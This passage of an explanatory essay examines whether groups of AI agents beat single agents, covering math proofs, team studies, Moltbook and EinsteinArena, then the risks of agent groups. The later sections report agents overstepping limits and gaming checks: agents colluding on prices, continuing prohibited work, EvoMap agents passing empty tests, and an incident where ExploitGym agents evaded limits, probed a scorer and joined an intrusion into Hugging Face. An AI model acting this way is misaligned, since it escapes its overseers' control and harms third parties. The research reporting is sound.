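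The new model and the work of OpenAI's staff may also explain part of the success. OpenAI describes the model as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Staff chose the problems, judged after the Euler result that Navier–Stokes was the most promising, and passed findings between groups that could not talk to each other. So staff designed part of the coordination, even if the agents organised much of the work inside each group.

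The agents also had human work to build on. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to build a breakdown from an infinite series of smooth layers, but the outside force in their solutions was not smooth enough for the prize. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's system relied heavily on this work, as did the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster and Alpöge had just used several AI models to solve a version of the Euler problem with an outside force, and their account does not mention a swarm of thousands of agents. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to theirs, though Bubeck says its Euler proof was entirely different. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released.

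The Euler result would be the better one to repeat. OpenAI could give 100 isolated agents, running the version of the model from the start of September, the same problem and the same number of tokens, and see whether any of them finds a proof. Success by several agents would suggest that the messages contributed little to the original result, while no success in a few attempts would make the evidence that working as a group helped much stronger. The test would cost far less than a second run with 10,000 agents.

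### Which tasks gain and which lose?

The most extensive controlled comparison is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT that covers 260 combinations of model, task and team design. It compares a single agent with teams whose members work separately, debate with one another, work under a coordinator, or combine the last two. The single agent got as many reasoning turns as a whole team. The table shows how much higher or lower the best and worst team designs scored than the single agent.

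| Task | Single agent's score | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Research on the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Over all tasks and designs, the average change was −0.3%. Financial analysis gained most because the work divides naturally. One agent can read a company's filings, a second can follow news about regulators and a third can look at operations, while a coordinator combines their findings. A single agent went through the same sources one by one and ran out of turns before it had covered enough of them.

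Each step of crafting in Minecraft depends on the one before. A single agent made a wall from a stone called diorite in three turns: it looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A coordinated team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. The first two jobs were unnecessary, since a lookup takes one turn and every agent could see the inventory.

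Splitting the budget makes this worse. If a team of three has 12 turns in total, each agent has four. One agent with all 12 turns can easily finish a job with eight steps in a fixed order, but in the team at least one agent has to hand over unfinished work. The next agent knows only what the first agent wrote in its message. If the first agent forgot to say that it had used up the wood, the next may plan to use wood that is gone.

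Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent scores above about 45%. Their own results fit it only loosely. On office tasks, a single agent scored well above that threshold, but one team design still did better. On command-line tasks, a single agent scored below it, but most team designs did worse. Whether a task can be divided seems to be a better guide. The study is also a weak test of what isolated agents can do, because it joined their results together without a vote or a check.

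#### A fairer comparison

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, explain why a single agent that can see all the information should have the advantage. Let $C$ be that information and $M$ a message that summarises it for a second agent. The first agent could work out anything the second can work out from $M$, since it could write the same message to itself and continue from there. The second agent may do worse, because $M$ can lose information about the right answer that was in $C$ and can't add any.

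The argument assumes that the agent makes perfect use of $C$, and it fails when the text is so long or noisy that the agent misses things. It also doesn't apply when each agent holds information that the others lack, as paired agents usually do. Tran and Kiela tested the prediction on questions that require linking several facts, such as where the director of a certain film was born. When a single agent and a group had the same number of thinking tokens, the single agent was best or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning.

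Many earlier successes of teams look weaker after a comparison like this. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine studies, including those by Kim and by Tran and their colleagues. Teams had beaten one answer from a single agent in 123 comparisons, but 53 of those wins disappeared when the single agent could also answer several times and combine its answers. The other 70 wins remained, though sampling a few answers may still use less computing than running the team. Six of the nine studies set out to question the value of teams, so the proportion may differ in the wider literature.

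Larger teams also take more effort to coordinate. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent in teams of about eight, and in larger teams coordination began to dominate. The team size that produces the best quality may be different, and it surely depends on the task, as the 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes suggest.

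### When talking makes answers worse

A simple model from *PACE* shows why discussion can help a weak group and harm a strong one. In each round, suppose a wrong agent becomes right with probability $a$ and a right agent becomes wrong with probability $b$. If a share $p$ of the agents are right, the expected change is

$$\Delta p = (1-p)\,a - p\,b$$

Suppose a fraction $p$ of a group's answers are right, and each round of revision corrects a fraction $a$ of the wrong answers but changes a fraction $b$ of the right ones to wrong. Revision then raises accuracy only while $p$ is below $a/(a+b)$. With $a$ = 0.3 and $b$ = 0.1, the threshold is 75%. A group that starts at 60% rises to 66% after one round, but one that starts at 90% falls to 84%. A checker can reject the harmful revisions, which lowers $b$ and moves the threshold towards 100%.

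Discussion can also hide mistakes. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of Llama 3.1, a small model from 2024, debate exam questions. The debates were about as accurate as votes among isolated copies that used no more tokens. But the debaters all agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five isolated copies. Anyone who treats agreement as a sign of reliability would trust the debate more, even though it was no more accurate.

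Even private information did not help these agents much. In another test, each of five agents knew four shared facts that favoured the wrong candidate for a job and two private facts that favoured the right one. They chose correctly 18% of the time, which is worse than guessing among the four candidates. One agent with all the facts was right 92.5% of the time. The group failed mainly because its members seldom shared their private facts, and all five shared them fully in only 6% of cases. A stronger model might share more, but paired agents may also fail to pool what they know.

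#### Agents that compromise with an expert

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, asked whether agents defer to a member that knows better. In one task, four agents rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon, and one of them has the expert's reasons. The team's error was about 80% larger than the expert's, whether or not the others knew who the expert was. Human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is, but the agents tended to compromise. If the expert put the heating unit near the bottom and another agent wanted it near the top, a third would suggest eighth place. Teams of eight did worse than teams of four or two.

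This habit also helped when one agent had instructions to sabotage the ranking. The others diluted that agent's advice too, and the ranking was barely worse.

Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of stronger models on five sets of exam questions. On four of the sets, the teams scored only 0.5 to 2 percentage points below their best member, a gap that could easily be chance with 100 questions per set. On the fifth, competition mathematics, the teams scored 63% and the best member 73.5%. The paper reports shortfalls of 6–41%, but these are measured against a hypothetical member who is right whenever any member is right. So free discussion wasted some expertise, but usually far less than those shortfalls suggest.

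### A market of weak agents

If agents don't defer to the right colleague on their own, prices might direct the work instead. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues at Harvard (2026) built a market in which agents bid for the right to act. The idea goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices let people use knowledge that no central planner could collect.

All the agents run on the same model and differ only in their prompts. Each has a fixed bid and a condition for waking up, such as "there is a plan but no calculation yet". At each step, the highest bidder among the awake agents acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The agent that completes the task collects the reward. Suppose a planner bids 3, a calculator then bids 5, and the right answer earns 10. The planner pays 3 to the house and receives 5 from the calculator, so it gains 2. The calculator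 pays 5 and earns 10, so it gains 5. The planner profits even though it didn't produce the answer, because it left the problem in a state that another agent would pay for.

Every agent pays rent between tasks. Agents whose balance falls below zero go bankrupt, and the system replaces them with corrected versions. Rich agents produce slightly altered copies of themselves. A new agent gets a bid just above its rivals' so that it wins its first auction and can be tested. The agents compete for each turn but depend on one another for income.

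Most agents were deliberately restricted. In mathematics they could write only about 128 tokens at a time, and in finance each had just one of four tools. The baseline was an unrestricted agent on the same model.

| Task | Market | One unrestricted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, best run | 57.0% | 51.9% |
| Mathematics, average run | 43.9% | 51.9% |
| Financial research, average run | 52.5% | 45.0% |
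| Chip design, energy × delay (lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1 |

In mathematics, the market's average run was less accurate than the single agent. The best-known result, a rise in accuracy from 15.9% to 57%, came from the market's best run. The finance result is stronger, but the market had practised on 30 tasks and the single agent had not. Another method in which agents improve with experience reached 50%.

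Tests with parts of the market removed suggest that the auctions matter less than the turnover of agents. In finance, the average fell from 52.5% to 48% without auctions, to 33.5% without copies of successful agents and to 26% without replacements for failed ones. Most of the gain seems to come from selection improving the agents' prompts. A newcomer with all four tools never took over the market from the specialists.

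The market easily beats its best member, because the restrictions on each member leave it unable to do much alone. But someone who wanted the task done would remove those restrictions, so an unrestricted agent is the more relevant comparison. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) reports that the researchers still plan to compare the market with a stronger model and with a single model that gets the same computing budget. So far they have tested only 10 to 17 agents at a time.

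### Is collective stupidity just as likely?

The network scientist Petter Holme doubts that groups of agents will produce something brilliant. His blog post *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* is a friendly reply to the *Science* essay by Evans and colleagues. Holme points out that human groups also have mechanisms that make them stupid, as in public debates about AI. Each additional investment in scientific research now yields less, which suggests to him that collective intelligence doesn't scale well.

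Holme then offers a thought experiment in which collective intelligence once outweighed collective stupidity and brought us to our present knowledge, but the two now cancel out. Because AI has learned what we know, agents would stop making progress where we have. Holme doesn't claim that this is true, only that nobody knows whether it or the hopeful story is right.

The first half of his case has held up well. Agents share their errors, talk one another into unanimous mistakes and outvote the member that knows better. Kim and colleagues' average change of −0.3% combines a gain of 81% in finance with a loss of 70% in Minecraft, and a different choice of tasks would have moved it up or down, so its closeness to zero doesn't establish the balance that Holme describes. Groups have no single net effect across tasks, and a developer who knows whether the task can be divided and whether anyone can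 check the answer can often predict whether a group will help or hurt.

Holme's claim of a wall is harder to defend after the Navier–Stokes proof in September. The agents started from a human strategy but got past a point where human mathematicians had been stuck, however much or little their messages contributed. Holme could fairly reply that mathematics is a special case because a computer can reject every false proof. Politics, strategy and most conversation on an open forum have no such check, and the evidence for collective stupidity is stronger there.

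Holme also recommends that we stop arguing by analogy with human society. The evidence on this is mixed. Steiner's distinction between kinds of task, made for human groups, works well for agents, but the expectation that a team will listen to its expert does not. Holme's last worry is that people with a stake in AI make the boldest promises about it. Only OpenAI has the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof, so for now no outsider can run the comparison that would show what the 10,000 agents gained by talking to each other.

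## Is the largest open society of agents collectively intelligent?

Anyone with an agent can post a question on Moltbook and read the replies, whereas only OpenAI can repeat the Navier–Stokes run. In the Superminds Test, published in April 2026, Li and colleagues posted questions there to find out whether a society of two million registered agents, which nobody had organised for the purpose, could satisfy their inequality by outperforming its best member.

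Researchers placed probing agents in the society to post tests and record the responses. The other agents could comment, reply and vote as usual, with no indication that the posts were tests.

### Three tiers

The top tier is joint reasoning, in which agents together solve a problem too hard for any one of them. This requires them to combine facts that different agents supply, which Li and colleagues call information synthesis. To combine facts, agents must at least read and respond to one another's messages, which is the bottom tier, basic interaction. A failure at the top could have many causes, so the lower tiers help to identify the cause.

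To test joint reasoning, probing agents posted 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions that leading models could not answer reliably at the time. One question is how many paired tendons a small oval bone in hummingbirds supports.

To test information synthesis, probing agents posted 103 school maths problems, with the facts for each scattered across its thread. In one post, an agent asks how many basketball points Ara scored over four years. Other probing agents add, in separate comments, that she has been on the team for four years, plays 40 games a year and scores 21 points a game. The arithmetic is easy (the answer is 3,360), but an agent has to read all the comments to do it.

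The bottom tier was a set of 50 counting games. In each game, a post gave a starting number and a rule, such as counting in threes, and each agent was supposed to reply with only the next number.

| Tier | Posts | Posts with a comment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reasoning | 2,158 | 35 (1.6%) | 3 threads right |
| Information synthesis | 103 | 10 (9.7%) | 11 of 17 comments right |
| Basic interaction | 50 | 15 (30%) | 6 of 17 comments right |

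### What the exam questions can tell us

Li and colleagues scored the exam threads in two ways, with a language model as judge:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{individual}} = \frac{\text{questions with at least one correct comment}}{\text{all questions}}$$

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{joint}} = \frac{\text{questions that the thread as a whole gets right}}{\text{all questions}}$$

For the joint score, the judge could accept a thread in which several comments each supplied a step, even if none contained the full answer. The joint score could therefore have exceeded the score for single comments if agents reasoned well together. It was slightly lower, as three threads were correct as a whole (0.14%) and four questions drew a correct comment (0.19%).

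For the best-member baseline, the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two models that many of the forum's agents ran on. Alone, GPT-5.2 scored 7.0% (about 150 questions) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 15.7% (about 340). If the inequality is taken literally, the society fails it by a factor of 50 to 110.

Nearly all of this gap is silence, as we can see by splitting the joint score into the share of questions that drew a comment and the share of those threads that were right:

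$$\frac{35}{2158} \times \frac{3}{35} \approx 1.6\% \times 8.6\% \approx 0.14\%$$

The single models had to answer every question, while the agents on the forum could skip questions, so Li and colleagues also compared the two on the 35 questions with comments. The threads were right on 3 (8.6%), GPT-5.2 on 5 (14.3%) and Sonnet 4.6 on 7 (20.0%). These differences are too small to give a clear ranking. If these were separate samples, a gap at least as wide as the one between 3 and 7 would turn up by chance about 30% of the time.

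The models' scores also vary from run to run. In another part of the study, GPT-5.2 answered the same 35 questions again and got only 3 right, the same number as the forum, while Sonnet 4.6 got 6. The threads averaged about three comments, so the second comparison is between one model and a few commenters, and it provides very little evidence about a society of two million.

In another way, the baseline is too low. Li and colleagues describe the two models as an upper bound on what any single agent in the society could achieve, but they ran both with reasoning switched off. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, got 15 of the 35 questions right elsewhere in the same study. A fairer baseline would widen the gap on the full exam. Both baseline models are also about a year old. Newer ones would surely do better, but so might a forum whose agents run on newer models. A current comparison would require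 testing both again.

### The easier tasks

Agents ignored 93 of the 103 maths problems. The other ten drew 17 comments, of which 12 tried to solve the problem and 11 succeeded. Agents also ignored 35 of the 50 counting games. The other 15 drew 17 comments, of which seven tried to continue the sequence and ten were spam or off-topic. Six of the seven attempts were correct, and one had the wrong format. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents can put information together but rarely do.

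That seems right for a single agent reading a thread, but neither task got far enough to show agents working together. In the maths problems, every fact came from a probing agent, so one regular agent could solve the problem alone by reading the page. Groups whose members each hold private facts face a harder problem, because someone first has to decide to share them.

The counting games have a similar gap. With 17 comments spread over 15 posts, at least 13 posts had exactly one comment, and the first agent to reply only has to read the opening post. The games were meant to test whether agents continue from where others left off, but one regular agent rarely had to follow another.

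### Does a thread help somebody who reads it?

A discussion might be useful even if it never reaches the answer. To measure this, Li and colleagues took the comments on the 35 exam questions, removed those that stated an answer, and gave the remainder to a separate model along with the question. Helpfulness is the change in that model's accuracy:

$$\Delta_{\text{help}} = \mathrm{Acc}(\text{question and thread}) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{question alone})$$

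They did this with nine models. The table converts their percentages to numbers of questions.

| Model | Right without the thread | Right with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 11 |
| GPT-5 | 8 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 | 11 |

With the threads, three models improved, one stayed level and five declined, and the nine models' total of right answers fell from 57 to 54. The paper's caption lists four improvements and four declines, and its text mentions only three declines, leaving out the two Gemini models that lost the most. GPT-5.2's gain of two questions is no larger than the difference between its two runs without a thread, so most of these changes could be noise.

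At least one comment plausibly helped. GPT-5.1 had answered that a transformation turns a sphere into an ellipsoid, and it corrected its answer after reading a comment on how squaring each coordinate distorts shapes. But of 111 comments, 76.5% were off-topic or merely polite, and only ten contained correct or partly correct reasoning.

### Why did so few agents answer?

Li and colleagues blame sparse and shallow interaction, and they argue that their test posts were not a special case because replies are shallow all over Moltbook. Other studies of the forum also found that replies are shallow. But that doesn't explain why most of the test posts got no replies, which was unusual even on Moltbook.

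In the forum's first two months, 61.3% of posts written in ordinary language drew at least one comment, according to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*. Even lines of code for minting tokens drew one 8.2% of the time, five times as often as the exam questions. Over eight months, the data of De Marzo and colleagues put the figure for all posts at 44%. (Lu and colleagues write that 93.5% of posts get no reply, which is far from the other counts. They may have confused posts with comments, since Holtz gives the same percentage for comments that nobody answered.)

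So the general habits of Moltbook's agents cannot explain a non-response rate of 98.4%. One likely reason is that the posts came from unknown agents. *Form Without Function* found that an author's karma was the best predictor of whether a post would get comments, ahead of the post's length, and that newcomers without karma got almost no attention. Any probing agent with a new account would have started with this disadvantage.

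Another possibility is that there were too many test posts. As the tasks get easier, the share of posts with a comment rises from 1.6% to 9.7% to 30%, but the number of posts also falls, from 2,158 to 103 to 50. We therefore can't tell whether agents avoided hard questions or commented less because there were so many posts. The closest thing to a replication is an earlier, smaller probe by Li, Li and Zhou (2026), described in The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void*. They planted 45 posts asking who the forum's influential users were and which posts were worth reading. A third drew comments, about the same share as for the counting games. Only five posts drew a comment that named a user or a post, and most of those references were invalid.

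Some posts may not have been visible. From 25 February, an agent had to solve a maths puzzle before its post appeared publicly, and *Form Without Function* found that two thirds of posts in the following week were still pending. If probing agents posted after that date and some of their posts stayed pending, no one could have replied to those posts.

The potential audience was also much smaller than two million, because most registered agents never posted or commented. De Marzo and colleagues found that the number of agents active each week peaked near 124,000 at launch and later fell by more than 90%.

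The rate of replies on the forum has little to do with the agents' ability, since one change to their instructions cut it sharply without making them any less capable. On 5 February, Moltbook told agents to check in every 30 minutes instead of every few hours. *Form Without Function* reports that the share of posts with a comment then fell from 90.1% to 32.0% because new posts multiplied faster than comments.

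Lu and colleagues also think that ability is not the problem, but they blame the star-shaped threads, in which commenters ignore one another. They put 22 models into small groups arranged as pairs, stars or circles where everyone talks to everyone. Within each arrangement, members took part about equally evenly whichever model was used, according to their measure. This is weak support, because the researchers chose who talked to whom and so largely fixed the measure in advance. Models also behaved very differently within the same arrangement. Almost all of the GPT-5.4 agents adopted a proposed norm, while almost none of the GLM-5 agents did. Most of the test posts also received no comments, so they never became star-shaped threads.

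### Would agents answer if they had a reason to?

An agent gains nothing by answering a stranger's exam question on Moltbook, because the site doesn't reward good answers. Its instructions asked agents to be sociable, for instance to "be the friend who shows up", but not to solve problems. When a paired agent answers, its owner also pays for the tokens, so an agent that ignores a question about hummingbird bones may be serving its owner well. Most people would ignore it too, and Li and colleagues did not test how many of the questions would go unanswered on a human forum.

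It is also unclear whether a reward would motivate the agents themselves. According to *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026), Moltbook offers only limited evidence that they have stable goals of their own, so a reward might have to work through their owners.

The mbc-20 token posts suggest that owners who see a gain can get much of the forum working on a task within days. Owners could claim the tokens on a blockchain and set up their agents to collect them, and token posts made up 62.8% of all posts on the forum in its first two months. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* counts 115,648 agents that made token posts, nearly twice as many as the 62,402 engaged in ordinary conversation, and only 3.6% did both. But minting tokens takes no thought or cooperation, so a prize would not necessarily have produced good answers to exam questions.

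This division may also explain why studies of Moltbook disagree so much. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) suggests that these studies describe different parts of the same population.

Better evidence on paid questions comes from EvoMap, a network on which agents share reusable instructions and earn credits. *Behind EvoMap* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 92,414 tasks that were open to any agent. The tasks received about 1.3 submissions each on average, but only 18% were resolved. Of the resolved tasks, 55% offered credits, compared with 48% of the unresolved ones. This implies that about 20% of tasks with a reward were resolved, compared with 16% of those without. Among tasks that offered credits, the median reward was 80 credits for resolved tasks and 50 for unresolved ones.

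These differences are small, and people may have attached rewards to a different kind of task. EvoMap also shows how a reward can go wrong. Agents earned credits when the network approved their instructions for public listing, whether or not anybody used them, and nobody used 98% of the instructions. Over 84% of the approved ones had passed a quality check with an empty test, such as a command that only prints a line of text. If Moltbook had rewarded every comment on an exam question, it would probably have received many more polite comments.

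### An open platform where agents did build on one another

*Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a platform that opened in March 2026 and lists unsolved mathematical problems. Anyone's agent can join, download the best solutions so far and discuss them in a forum. A public program checks every submission, which makes success harder to fake, and a leaderboard shows the results. By May, agents there had set new records on 11 problems.

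One of them is the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions it is six, as we can see by arranging coins around another coin of the same size. In 11 dimensions the exact number is unknown, and the best known arrangement before EinsteinArena had 593 spheres.

The agents tried to place 594 spheres without overlap, and their score was the total overlap. CHRONOS made small improvements to an early attempt. Gradient found a different arrangement with an overlap of 0.156, which several agents then improved only slightly. alpha_omega_agents then found a new arrangement with an overlap of 0.0119. Starting from that arrangement, KawaiiCorgi restated the problem so that a standard method could reduce the overlap almost to zero. It then noticed that nearly all the numbers describing the angles between spheres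 were close to whole numbers. By making them exact, it got a valid arrangement of 594 spheres.

The last ten of the 604 spheres in the published record were added later, when Bianchi and colleagues had agents extend the result, so it is harder to credit the open platform with those ten. They also report no equal-compute baseline, so we can't tell how much the exchange between agents added. The result does show agents from different owners picking up one another's unfinished work, which the Superminds Test looked for on Moltbook and almost never saw.

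EinsteinArena differs from Moltbook in too many ways to say which matters most. Its agents came to work on these problems, and several owners cared enough to publish their agents' methods. Its checker also rejects wrong answers, so they do no lasting damage. A simpler experiment would be to repeat the Superminds Test from established accounts, post only a few questions a day and offer a prize for a correct answer on a random half of them. If agents gave good answers when there was a prize, their silence in the first test was mostly due to a lack of motive. If they still ignored the questions or answered them badly, the case that they lack the ability would be much stronger.

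Even if agents on Moltbook answered each other more often, they might still give the most attention to the wrong agents. In *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (2026), agents had to answer questions from five standard tests on their own and then discuss them under different forms of organisation. Accuracy rose on all five tests in the "competence-aligned" society, where influence presumably goes to the agents most likely to be right, but fell on most of them in the "competence-misaligned" society. On Moltbook, attention depends heavily on karma, and *Form Without Function* found that karma had almost nothing to do with how much an agent contributed. The five accounts with the most karma had written an average of ten posts each.

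## When does a group of agents become more dangerous than its members?

A group of agents is more dangerous than its members when it causes harm that no member would or could have caused alone. An agent that would never think of a forbidden shortcut may take one that another agent recommends, and a group may carry out a plan that needs more time or skill than any single agent has. The agents on EinsteinArena set records because they could continue one another's unfinished work, and an agent can continue another's harmful plan in the same way.

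Large numbers alone don't make a group more dangerous than its members. If a thousand agents each send one rude email, the total is a thousand whether or not the agents know of each other. As with collective intelligence, the fair comparison is with the same number of agents that cannot communicate. A group can do more harm than these isolated agents because its members can share discoveries, divide up the work, or conform to a majority.

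### One agent finds it, the others use it

Suppose each agent has a 0.1% chance of finding some harmful way to finish its task. If the agents search independently, the chance that at least one of 1,200 finds it is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1200} \approx 0.70$$

A developer who tested one agent a hundred times would miss the problem about nine times in ten. In isolation, 1,200 such agents would produce 1.2 harmful cases on average. If a finder can tell the others and 60% of them copy it, the average rises to about 500, although no agent has become any more inclined to look for trouble. (Copies of one model probably tend to find or miss the same things. This makes it less likely that anyone finds the harmful route, but more likely that several do if one does.)

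Whether a group becomes more dangerous than its members depends heavily on how readily its agents copy one another. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, measured this in 20 scenarios with four model set-ups. On normal tasks, agents took a prohibited action in 0–5% of cases. When the researchers gave them a record of half-finished unsafe work and told them to continue, they took one in 40–95% of cases. Agents seem to resist direct requests better, since the rate was 5 to 45 percentage points lower when a user asked for the same harm directly.

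Wu and colleagues produced the unsafe work with a modified model and inserted it as if it were earlier history. A message from a stranger might influence an agent less. They also did not observe a chain of agents passing the behaviour on by themselves.

They compare such a chain to an epidemic, which grows when new cases appear faster than old ones recover. If each affected agent reaches five others before it stops or corrects itself, and 10% of those adopt the plan, each case leads to an average of half a new case and the outbreak dies out. At 40%, each case leads to two more and the outbreak grows. Making the first discovery rarer would delay such an outbreak without making it smaller.

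### Dividing the work

Division of labour can hide harm as well as make it possible. Suppose one agent looks up where somebody lives, another finds out when they'll be away, and a third identifies their burglar alarm. Each search could be innocent, but the combined results would help someone plan a burglary. Checking each agent's requests separately would not reveal the danger.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) describes a comparison between single agents and organisations of several agents. All of them used models trained to follow Claude's constitution, the principles Anthropic wrote for its models. The organisations achieved business goals more effectively but did worse on ethical criteria. Divided responsibility might explain this, since an agent that sees only its own part of a task may not recognise the purpose of the whole. But nobody had established that the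 individual agents were perfectly aligned before they started working together.

### Going along with the majority

To study this pressure, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, replaced the meaningless labels of the earlier majority experiments with real opinions. They added the agents' own preference, $h$, to the curve with the majority force β:

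$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\{\tanh[\beta(m + h)] + 1\}$$

As before, $P(m)$ is the chance that an agent chooses the first opinion when that opinion's lead is $m$. A positive $h$ means the agents prefer the first opinion.

With β = 2 and $h$ = 0.2, an agent that sees an even split chooses its preferred opinion 69% of the time, and a group that starts from an even split usually settles on that opinion. But if 94% of the group already holds the other opinion, the majority's influence outweighs the preference, and the group can keep that opinion for a long time. If $h$ rises to 0.3, the agent chooses its preferred opinion 77% of the time at an even split, and a large group settles on it from any starting point. A small difference in individual preference can therefore decide whether a bad majority lasts.

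The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. A lasting majority could form against the model's own preference on more than 60% of the pairs for Gemma 3 27B, 60% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT. Unlike the collective bias in the naming game, such a majority goes against a preference that single agents clearly have.

Outsiders can also push a group into such a state. On a question about gender and biological sex, 35 agents that never changed their minds joined 50 ordinary ones, and the new majority remained after the 35 left. On renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. De Marzo and colleagues warn that small numbers of manipulators can tip a group, but the 35 agents made up 41% of theirs. In this study, "misaligned" means only that the group holds the opposite of its model's default opinion. The results show how a bad majority could sustain itself, but the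 agents harmed no one.

The effect of conformity also depends on who the agents are. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that the social group researchers assigned to models affected how much they conformed. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), which covers 1,584 group simulations in 16 languages, found that raising the share of agents with safety instructions reduced harmful group behaviour in English but increased it in Japanese. The increase appeared only with a Llama model, so it is not a general rule about Japanese, but it shows that safety instructions can affect a group in ways the developer did not intend.

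### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies group failures by what the agents want and whether we want them to cooperate. Miscoordination means agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together. Conflict means agents with partly different goals end up with a result that could have been better for some of them and worse for none. Collusion means agents cooperate where we want them to compete, as in a market.

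In one test of miscoordination, two driving agents had to make way for an emergency vehicle. Before training on local driving conventions, they failed in 2 of 40 simulations. After one learned the American convention of pulling over to the right and the other learned an Indian convention of pulling over to the left, they failed in 31 of 40. Each convention works when all drivers follow it, so testing either agent with others trained the same way would not have revealed the problem. The agents ran on GPT-3.5, and newer ones might ask each other what to do, but asking doesn't help when they have only a split second to decide.

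The bidding wars in the *SCARCE* experiment are a mild example of conflict, since higher bids could not create more computer time. If all the agents had lowered their bids by the same proportion, they could have kept the same order and saved credits for later.

*Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which agents chose how much of a product to sell. The agents learned to divide the market between them and keep profits above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. A simple example with two sellers and two towns shows why this is profitable. The price in each town is €10 minus the number of units on sale there, and production costs nothing. If both sellers compete in both towns, the price settles at €3.33 and each earns about €22 in total. If each takes one town for itself, the price is €5 and each earns €25, so both agents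 serve their owners better at the customers' expense.

Collusion is harder to prevent than miscoordination. Hammond and colleagues expect more capable agents to coordinate better on a common goal, whereas conflict and collusion may get worse with capability because they stem from the agents' incentives. Pierucci and colleagues cite evidence that just telling agents not to collude may fail, while rules enforced from outside the agents can work.

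### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from a test called ExploitGym and intended each agent to work alone. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. About 1,200 of the agents found one another on an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. The agents worked around the limits OpenAI had set, and about 700 joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

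The most detailed independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by researchers at METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. According to them, the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could get a passing score on tasks that seemed impossible. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the huge joint effort to get around it was unnecessary.

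#### How the group organised itself

The board began with one stuck agent's request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had sent 1,188 messages. After about ten hours, a new agent with the same task and a larger budget introduced itself, and the first agent handed over its notes. The new agent became an influential coordinator, although it gave only about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received work that could be traced back to it.

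The agents also developed rules for shared resources. A file could have an "owner", and any agent could call "HOLD" or "VETO" to stop an action. In one case, a file that only its owner was supposed to write disappeared, and the owner did not answer. Another agent wondered whether breaking the rule was worse than leaving the file missing. It looked up what others had done in a similar case, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. In other cases, the rules worked badly. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and then went ahead, and some agents ignored requests to pause.

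These rules are more plausibly the agents' own than those in *SCARCE*, because nobody had planned for these agents to meet. But the rules resemble those common in offices with a shared drive, and enforcement was again weak.

Some agents also risked their own tasks to gather information for the others. Some acted as recruiters, looking for volunteers who had little budget left or believed they had already disqualified themselves. One volunteer's experiment permanently ended its run, and others warned against repeating it. Another agent still had a very large budget and worried about giving up its chance, but agreed after others urged it to. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Many volunteers thought they had little to lose, so their sacrifices were often smaller than they sound.

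#### Did the group make the agents more dangerous?

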